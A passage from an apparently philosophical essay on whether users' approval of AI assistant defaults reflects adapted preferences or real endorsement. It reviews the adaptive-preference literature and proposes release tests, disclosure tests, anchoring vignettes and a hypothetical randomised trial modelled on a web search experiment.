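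The share of approval that is adapted is just as uncertain. If adapted approval were given no weight, the default would keep 63% support if 10% of approval were adapted, and 28% if 60% were.

Discounting a user's approval does not turn it into opposition. When the discount lowers support from 70% to 42%, the share of users who oppose the default is still at most 30%. The approval of the 28% who adapted is weaker evidence than it seemed. If an observer leaves them out altogether, as one might with people who abstain in a vote, 42 of the remaining 72 users in every hundred approve, or 58%. Using the same survey and the same discount, a critic could therefore report that only a minority truly approve, while the developer could report that most of the users whose views count do.

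Shifting the burden of proof avoids this false precision. English courts sometimes do something similar with gifts. If a patient gives her house to her doctor, a court may presume that he took advantage of his influence over her, and he then has to show that she decided freely. The court does not calculate what fraction of the gift was voluntary. For AI, shifting the burden to the developer would need a trigger, such as evidence that users had very few alternatives or that someone had unlawfully removed alternatives. Otherwise any critic could demand proof from any developer. The shift could also be unfair to a developer whose users really endorse a default, because endorsement may be difficult to prove.

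Even so, it seems the best of the three approaches while nobody knows how common adaptation is. It also addresses the question in dispute, whether the developer may rely on its users' approval, without requiring anyone to put a value on each user's opinion.

### Is endorsement on reflection enough?

Bruckner argues that many adapted preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that people should presume so unless they have a reason not to. He separates good adapted preferences from bad ones by whether the person would endorse them on reflection, even if she formed them because her options were limited. He also resists the view that a person who aims low to avoid frustration must be wasting her life. On his view, if the teacher thought carefully about neutrality and approved of it, the school's refusal to offer anything else would be no reason to discount her conclusion.

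Enoch's hungry woman is the hardest case for this view, because she too would endorse her preference on reflection. The conditions that shaped her preference also shaped the values she would use to judge it. Bruckner acknowledges that the reflection must meet some standard, since people can reflect and still endorse preferences that contradict one another. But he thinks requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding, and he leaves open what lesser standard would be enough.

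Bruckner is also asking what a person has reason to pursue, while the critic is asking what a developer may claim. The teacher could have good reason to keep enjoying the neutral assistant even if her enjoyment didn't show that OpenAI should decide how it behaves. Still, few AI users have lived under anything like the hungry woman's conditions. If a user has thought about a default and approves of it, Bruckner's standard is probably good enough for her. It is less useful for the many users who have never thought about a default, because someone would have to guess what they would conclude.

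### Does adaptation explain anything?

Dorsey (2018) raises a more radical objection in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*. He argues that if the standard examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive, and that philosophers have been wrong to revise their theories in response to adaptation. He takes no position on whether the examples are problematic.

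An example that is not Dorsey's illustrates the point. The teacher has a colleague at another school who could always choose between a neutral assistant and one that argues. The colleague picked the neutral one because it was first on the list, and now prefers it out of habit. Neither woman has learned anything that supports her preference. It would be odd to discount the teacher's approval and count her colleague's in full when the only difference is that the teacher had no alternative. If the problem is that they have no good reason for their preferences, the same is true of everyone who approves of something out of habit or because of an advertisement. If the problem is injustice, adaptation is again not the reason to discount the teacher's approval, and here Enoch's account is close to Dorsey's.

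*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021), a reply to Dorsey, tries to locate the problem with adaptive preferences in the preferences themselves. It concedes that philosophers have offered many competing explanations of the problem and have reached no consensus.

The critic can also answer Dorsey without settling that dispute. Even if adaptation does not make a preference objectionable, it can be a sign that users would have approved of whatever the developer did. In the invented example of the self-confirming default, a large majority came to prefer whichever assistant the developer had given them, so their preference could not show which default was better. But habit could produce the same majorities in a market full of alternatives, so a consistent critic would have to discount the colleague's approval as well. Dorsey's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks only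 a shortage of alternatives can make approval unreliable.

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from the perspective of one time in her life and unobjectionable from the perspective of another, because some experiences transform people. When the school introduced the neutral assistant, the teacher might have been dismayed to learn that she would stop wanting one that argues. A year later she sees nothing to regret. A critic who favours her earlier view over her present one has to explain why it should have more authority. She had more options then, at least in her imagination, but less experience of teaching with AI.

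### The people whose word would count for less

Baber argues that the poor women in Nussbaum's examples are making do rather than adapting their preferences, and that they are badly off because they cannot get what they want. If so, a theorist who discounts their preferences has misread them. Baber adds that even people who have come to like bad conditions are usually better off if they get what they now want.

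If she is right, fewer users will have adapted than a critic might expect, and more will be making do. But making do is no more useful than adaptation to a developer who needs users' endorsement. Baber's point about acquired tastes concerns welfare. Giving the teacher the neutral assistant she now likes may well be best for her, but that doesn't show who should have chosen it.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes raised a related objection in 2009 about disability. Many disabled people say they are content and would not choose to be otherwise, and others often dismiss this as adaptation. Barnes argues that the dismissal assumes what it is supposed to show, that disability is bad for people. The same reasoning would let someone dismiss the testimony of gay people who are happy to be gay in a society that mistreats them. A critic of AI could make the same mistake. If she considers neutrality cowardly,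 she will readily see adaptation in people who like it and may never look for it in people who share her view.

The best protection against this is a test based only on how people's approval arose, regardless of whether the critic likes the default. Enoch's condition is such a test, but it also has to be applied carefully. Disabled people often suffer injustice, but it would be wrong to infer that injustice produced all their preferences, just as it would be wrong to infer this about the pianist. Barnes's example also shows that the people whose word others dismiss may know the most about the matter. For example, a teacher who has used a neutral assistant for a year knows things about it that a critic who has never taught with one does not.

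Khader is concerned about paternalism. Outsiders who decide that deprived people lack autonomy may feel free to make decisions for them. She therefore leaves autonomy out of her definition and favours working with people to improve their conditions over diagnosing them from a distance.

Enoch replies that a claim about a preference's autonomy is not a claim about the person's agency or responsibility. The hungry woman is as much an agent as anyone else, and the fault lies with the people who wronged her. He also treats whether a preference is autonomous and whether anyone should announce the answer as separate questions, and accepts that announcing it loudly could do harm.

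This reply works best when the discount applies to a company's argument. A critic who tells OpenAI that high satisfaction scores prove little has not told any user what to want or taken anything away from her. The reply is much weaker when an official body discounts individuals' responses. Suppose a government consulted the public on AI defaults and gave the teacher's response half weight because she had used only one assistant. She could reasonably take that as an insult, whatever philosophers say about her agency. In a vote or a consultation, sovereignty seems a good reason to give each person's response equal weight.

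### Nearly everyone has adapted to something

People always choose from limited options, and they learn many of their preferences from families and societies that treated them unfairly in some way. Enoch considers the objection that, on a demanding theory of justice, hardly any preference would count as autonomous. He replies that autonomy comes in degrees, so it would follow only that many preferences are less than fully autonomous. He finds this sad but believable, and blames politics and perhaps the human condition rather than his account.

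If everyone's preferences were discounted equally, the more popular default would still be more popular. A discount changes the comparison only if it falls more heavily on one side, so a critic of the default needs evidence that people who approve of it have adapted more than people who don't.

Rejection of AI can also be an adaptation to limited options. An accountant whose firm bans AI tools may decide that they are useless anyway, which is closer to the fable than the teacher's case is. People may also dislike a default more because they think it could still change, as in Laurin's experiments on driving laws. Suppose the 30% of users who did not approve of the default all reject it, and that 40% of them have adapted too. Excluding everyone who has adapted leaves 42% of the original users approving and 18% rejecting. Approval among the remaining users is still 70%, the same as before. Discounting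 only the approval would make every default look less popular than it is.

Someone would also have to decide whose acceptance to discount. A developer has an interest in finding that none of its users have adapted, while a rival or a campaign group would benefit from finding that most of them have. A government that wants to impose its own default could use the idea to dismiss public opposition. Enoch recommends modesty here, because it is often hard to tell whether, or how much, an injustice shaped a preference, and finding out may require asking people questions that nobody should ask. He also expects people to disagree about what counts as an injustice, and thinks that those who have to live together sometimes need to set such disputes aside.

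An independent body would reduce the risk of abuse if it published a rule in advance and applied it equally to approval and rejection. This would not remove the problem, since by then the body's members may have been using the same few assistants for years.

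## How can adapted acceptance be told apart from endorsement?

If a developer had to show that enough of its users' approval was their own, it would need more than a satisfaction survey, because the politics teacher might give the same answer whether she had learned, had adapted or was making do. An investigator could change the options available to her and see what she does, or ask her harder questions.

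### Offering the missing option

The simplest test is to ask a teacher whose assistant doesn't argue what she would choose if switching took no effort: "Suppose that tomorrow the school set up an assistant that argues, with all your lessons already rewritten for it. Which would you use?" The two assistants should differ only in this default, or she might pick the faster one. If she picks the one that argues, she had adapted to the current default without endorsing it.

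If she picks the neutral one, she may have learned or adapted, or she may unknowingly still be counting the effort of moving.

Or she may not know what she would prefer. *Preference Discovery* (2018) presents a theory and an experiment on tastes that people can learn only by trying things. Trying something new means giving up something else, so some people never try it and never learn whether they would like it. According to the theory, this is more likely for people who are impatient, averse to risk or poor, and for things that are rare, expensive or sold only in large quantities. An assistant that a school has to license for its whole staff seems to belong in that last group. The teacher has never taught with an assistant that argues, so her answer is a prediction, and it could be sincere but wrong.

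In the release test, an investigator makes the missing option available and sees whether the preference changes back. The school could install both assistants and ask the teacher again after a term. If she wants the one that argues as soon as it is available, her preference for the neutral one probably depended on having no alternative. If she wants it only after using it for several weeks, she may instead have learned something about it, so the timing of the question matters.

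A preference that lasts after release is harder to interpret, because it may persist through either learning or habit. Enoch's kidnapped pianist still loves the piano when he is free, and the woman who went hungry for her husband and sons might keep giving away her food after moving to a place where nobody expected her to do so. The release test gives the same result for both, although on Enoch's account only the pianist's preference is fully his own.

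The release also has to seem permanent. In Laurin's experiments on driving laws, people resisted a restriction when they thought it might not take effect. Similarly, a teacher who can have the other assistant for only one term might want it more because she expects to lose it. The test also works less well for a pupil who has used only neutral assistants since she was seven, because she has no earlier preference to return to.

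### What happened when people tried another search engine

The nearest real model for these tests is probably a web search experiment by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026). In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, they investigated why Google handles about 90% of the world's searches. In spring 2024 they recruited Americans who searched on a desktop or laptop computer, and a browser extension recorded which search engine each participant used over the next two months. The final analysis covers 1,461 people, 96% of whom started out using Google.

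The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to several groups. They asked the active-choice group which search engine they wanted as their default and guided them through the settings. They offered the paid-switch group money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks, and then gave them the same guided choice. They offered the changed-default group $10 to use Bing for two days and did not bring it up again.

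| Group of Google users | Bing's share of searches by the end | What the group helps to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | 2.5% | Preferring Google from staying because of effort or inattention |
| Paid switch, then active choice | 22% | Opinions formed before trying Bing from opinions formed after |
| Changed default, with no reminder | About 40% | Preferring Bing from not getting round to leaving it |

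The active-choice group faced a question close to "Would you switch if it took no effort?", but their answers had real consequences. Only 1.2% chose to switch to Bing, so hardly anyone was using Google just because switching was a nuisance.

Experience with Bing seems to have added about 20 points to its share. In the paid-switch group, 58% of those offered $10 switched, and a third of them kept Bing when they were free to go back. People who accept $10 to leave Google probably care less about it in the first place, so the fair comparison with the 1.2% is the 22% in the table, which includes people who turned the money down. People can evidently make a free choice, with real consequences, and choose differently after two weeks with the alternative.

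In the changed-default group, 81% took the offer. Bing's share of their searches was 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When Allcott and colleagues asked some of those who had kept Bing why, 38% said they wanted to, but 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort. A company that counted everyone who kept Bing as satisfied would have been wrong about many of them, and a release test that ended after a week would have included people who soon left.

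The experiment is less successful at separating learning from habit. Of the surveyed users who kept Bing once they were free to choose, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. Respondents could give several reasons, so at least 23% gave both. The distinction is crucial for identifying endorsement, but Allcott and colleagues had little need to make it, because learning and habit would both make Bing more valuable to users and have much the same effect on its market share.

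Some of their other results help a little. People who had tried Bing compared it with Google on a scale from −2 (Google is a lot better) to 2 (Bing is a lot better). Their average rating rose by 0.28 for the relevance of links and by 0.47 for privacy, although two weeks of searching can't have taught them much about how either company handles personal data. This suggests that they had partly just warmed to Bing. But people were also responding to how good the results were. When the browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some people, their rating of its overall quality rose by only about 0.16, compared with 0.54 for people who saw the normal order.

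The researchers also compared two groups of people who started out using Bing. They gave one group an active choice and paid the other to try Google first. Google ended up with 18% of searches in the first group and 16% in the second. If two weeks of use were enough to create a habit, the second group should have used Google more. Perhaps these people already knew what Google was like and had little to learn. But each group had only about 30 people, so the comparison isn't strong evidence.

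The experiment measured which product people chose and how good they thought it was, not whether they approved of its values. Someone might keep Bing for its reward points but dislike how it ranks political news. Google users could have switched to Bing at any time, so their low opinion of it need not have been sour grapes, and many of them may never have tried it. Many AI users could likewise accept one assistant's defaults because they have never used another, rather than because their preferences have adapted.

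### Telling people why they might approve

Colburn's account of covert influence suggests testing a preference differently, by telling the person what may have caused it and seeing whether she keeps it. The cinema manager could do this with the customer who wanted ice cream.

The investigator could tell the teacher that people often think less of things they can't have, and ask whether that might explain her change of mind. If her preference fades over the following weeks, it probably depended on her not having noticed this. If she keeps it, the investigator could consider her explanation for it. Colburn observes that an outsider explaining why a person wants something would usually include the person's own reasons. If a man says he plays the harp because he values playing it well, his friends will probably say the same. But if a cult has brainwashed someone who says she saw the light, an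 outsider's explanation will leave out her claim.

One practical difficulty is that the investigator has to tell people the cause of their approval before anyone knows what it is. People may also be suggestible. Researchers could check this by telling half of a group that a lack of alternatives might have influenced them, and telling the other half something equally plausible but false, such as that the assistant's soothing colours might have. If approval fell by the same amount in both halves, people would just be reacting to the idea that something had influenced them. The researchers would have to correct the false story afterwards. Some people might instead insist on their preference because they found the suggestion insulting.

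People who already know why their preference changed will also pass. Enoch thinks people so rarely keep a preference they recognise as adaptive that he does not trust anyone's judgement about such cases. Such cases may be more common with office software than with marriage or hunger. For example, a teacher who remembers giving up on the other assistant would learn nothing from the disclosure.

Knowing the cause of a preference also doesn't guarantee that it is a person's own. The philosopher John Christman once proposed, roughly, that a preference is a person's own if she would still endorse it after reflecting on how it came about. Enoch thinks cases like the hungry woman's refute this, and she might indeed learn the whole history of her community's rules about food and still approve of them.

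### Checking the reasons

The investigator can also ask the teacher for her reasons and check them against the evidence. If she says that more of her pupils commit to a verdict when the assistant doesn't give one, her notes from the year might show whether this is true. The investigator could also show the notes to teachers who are free to use either kind of assistant. If those teachers also find the notes persuasive, the evidence supports neutrality, whatever originally changed the first teacher's mind.

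It also helps to ask what would make her change it back. Suppose the notes show that her pupils were no more willing to commit than before. If she then says she would like to try the assistant that argues, her preference rested on the reason she gave. If she immediately gives a different reason for neutrality, and then another when that one fails, none of these reasons is likely to explain her preference.

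People often find good reasons after they have made up their minds, and those reasons may still support their approval. Enoch thinks a preference may be autonomous even if an injustice helped cause it, when the injustice and another cause would each have been enough by itself. The same could be true of the teacher if she stopped wanting the other assistant because she couldn't have it, then found evidence that would have convinced her anyway. Her approval would now rest on that evidence, even though it began as adaptation.

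Principles are harder to check than claims about pupils. If the teacher says that no machine that talks to millions of people should take sides, the investigator can't test this against classroom notes. The investigator can ask whether she would apply the principle to a newspaper with millions of readers, and if not, what the difference is. A consistent answer shows that she has thought about the principle, but she may still have adopted it because her alternatives were limited.

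Asking for reasons also favours people who are good at giving them. A colleague may have equally sound grounds for liking the neutral assistant but be unable to explain them to an interviewer. That colleague could still meet Colburn's condition for endorsement, which doesn't require people to be able to articulate their reasons.

### Making a preference one's own

Enoch also thinks a person can make a preference her own even if an injustice helped to form it. She might come to understand what was wrong with how it arose and then endorse it "with her eyes wide open". He offers this tentatively and thinks other conditions may be needed as well or instead. Requiring active reflection for every preference would be too demanding, but Enoch thinks it reasonable to ask more of a person when injustice helped to form her preference.

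Suppose one of the warehouse workers whose company used an assistant to discourage questions about unpaid overtime finds out about the instruction and is angry. He considers making a claim, compares the sum with the time it would take, and decides he really would rather spend his evenings with his family. He has now endorsed a preference he previously just had. The company still owes him the money, and it couldn't cite his decision as approval of what it did.

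The worker's preference passes the disclosure test if he still holds it after learning what caused it, which he might do out of habit. Making the preference his own is more demanding, because he has to judge it again with that knowledge.

The motives behind his new judgement must also be his own, as Enoch recognises. If the assistant has spent a year telling him that good workers don't complain, he may endorse his preference because he wants to be that kind of worker. An investigator would then have to ask where that wish came from, and it is unclear when to stop asking. Enoch adds that endorsing the preference may make the person's life as a whole more autonomous without fully repairing the preference itself.

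Most AI defaults involve no serious wrong to the user, so there is less to repair. If the teacher learns that the school's choice may have influenced her, checks her reasons and still approves, it is hard to see what more she could do to endorse the default.

### Does an 8 always mean the same thing?

A person's survey answers can also change because she uses the scale differently. Someone who has used only poor assistants may give a mediocre one 8 out of 10, while someone who has used better ones gives it 5. Survey researchers try to detect this with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary cases that everyone rates on the same scale.

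Suppose the teacher rates her assistant's fairness on political questions at 6 when she starts using it and at 8 a year later. Each time, she also rates an imaginary assistant that gives two arguments for a wealth tax and only one against. If her rating of the imaginary assistant rises from 4 to 6, she has probably just become a more generous rater. If it stays at 4, her opinion of her own assistant seems to have improved.

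The method could have helped with the health surveys that Sen discussed. Researchers might have asked widows and widowers to rate the health of an imaginary woman who gets out of breath on the stairs. If the widows had rated her as healthier, they would have been using a lower standard for good health than the widowers.

Vignettes work only if people understand the descriptions in the same way and judge the imaginary case by the standard they apply to their own. This is easier to assume about breathlessness than about fairness. Suppose the teacher has come to think that taking sides is unfair. She will give an imaginary assistant that takes sides a lower mark than she would have a year ago, even if she uses the scale exactly as before. The investigator is trying to measure her opinion of such assistants, so it can't also be the standard for measuring it. Vignettes can therefore show that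 an apparent rise in approval is only a change in how someone uses the scale, but not whether a real rise came from learning or adaptation.

### A trial for AI defaults

Researchers could adapt the search experiment to measure approval of an AI default. In a hypothetical study, 3,000 office workers have an assistant from their employers that stays neutral on contested political questions. The researchers randomly assign 1,000 workers to each of three groups. After a month, they ask everyone whether they approve of an assistant being neutral by default.

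| Group | What the workers get | Approve of neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| A | They keep their assistant and can't change it | 71% |
| B | They can move to a rival that takes sides, free of charge, with their files and chats transferred for them | 62% |
| C | They get the same offer, and also use the rival for the month | 55% |

The 9-point gap between groups A and B shows that offering an easy way to leave lowered approval. Some workers in group A have probably adapted, and would want a different kind of assistant if they could have one. But the offer may also have given group B new information. A worker who had assumed that every assistant was neutral now knows of one that isn't, and may prefer it. To separate these effects, the researchers could add a group that reads about the rival but can't switch to it. If 66% of that group approved of neutrality, information would account for 5 of the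 9 points and the chance to leave for the other 4.

The offer might also affect people in other ways. The gap would overstate adaptation if workers took the offer as a hint that their employer is unhappy with the old assistant. Or workers might be so pleased to have a choice that they rate everything more highly, which would make the gap understate adaptation.

The 7-point gap between B and C is the effect of using the rival for a month. By analogy with Bing, some workers probably learned that an assistant with opinions was more useful or less annoying than they had feared. Others may have enjoyed the novelty. The researchers could test for a novelty effect by asking again after six months, when it should have worn off.

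Workers in group C may also have got used to the rival's default, just as they had once got used to neutrality. A second trial could start with workers who already use an assistant that takes sides and give some of them a month with a neutral one. If their approval of neutrality rose by about 7 points, people in both trials might just have come to like whatever they had used most recently.

The two gaps add up to 16 points, but some of that may come from information, novelty or a new habit, so it doesn't show that 16% of the workers had adapted. Some of the 55% who still approve in group C may also have adapted, since an adapted preference can last longer than a month. Their approval is better evidence for the default than group A's because they kept it under better conditions, but the researchers would still need to ask about their reasons before calling it endorsement.

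Office workers are better subjects than ordinary consumers for this trial. Most consumers can already leave, so offering them an easy exit would change little, and the tiny effect of active choice on Google users suggests that groups A and B might give nearly the same answers. Assigning whole workplaces to each group would also be wise, because colleagues talk to each other, but the trial would then need to be larger to be equally precise.

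### Answers that change by themselves

People also give different answers to the same moral question at different times. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like how long they had waited, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. The analysis covers 404 people who answered in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session.

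When people faced the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were less consistent when the choice was difficult for them. The rates may well be higher among the general public, because the analysis left out people who failed attention checks or completed fewer than three sessions.

Keswani and colleagues don't think all of this is random. Some people relied on fewer patient features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. The choices alone could not show which, even with hundreds of answers from one person.

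Random assignment protects the trial from part of this problem. If answers are equally unstable in all three groups, the instability won't create a gap between them on average, but it can make a real gap look smaller. Suppose each worker has a settled view and gives the opposite answer one time in ten. The measured gap between two groups will then be, on average, 80% of the true one, so a true gap of about 11 points between A and B would show up as 9.

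Chance differences between the groups also matter. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 13 points for the 9-point gap and from about 3 to 11 for the 7-point gap. With 200 in each, both intervals would include zero.

### Why the trial can't sort individuals

Each worker is in only one group, so the researchers know whether a woman in group A approves of neutrality when she can't leave, but not whether she would have approved if she could leave. They can estimate how much approval depends on being unable to leave, but they can't identify which workers' approval depends on it.

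The trial's results don't show how many workers would stop approving if they could leave. Approval might be 9 points lower in group B because 9 workers in every hundred would stop approving and nobody would start. But the results would be the same if 38 would stop and 29 others would start, since 71 − 38 + 29 = 62. Some might well start, because a worker who resents having neutrality imposed on her may find that she likes it once she is free to leave.

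Asking each person before and after the offer would be of limited help. If one answer in ten goes against the person's settled view, about 18% of workers will answer differently the second time without having changed their minds. The researchers couldn't tell these workers from the ones whose views had changed. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

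Suppose the teacher was one of the 71% in group A who approved. If nothing else is known about her, the chance that an easy exit would have changed her answer is between 13% (9 out of 71) and 54% (38 out of 71). Someone would have to talk to her to narrow that range.
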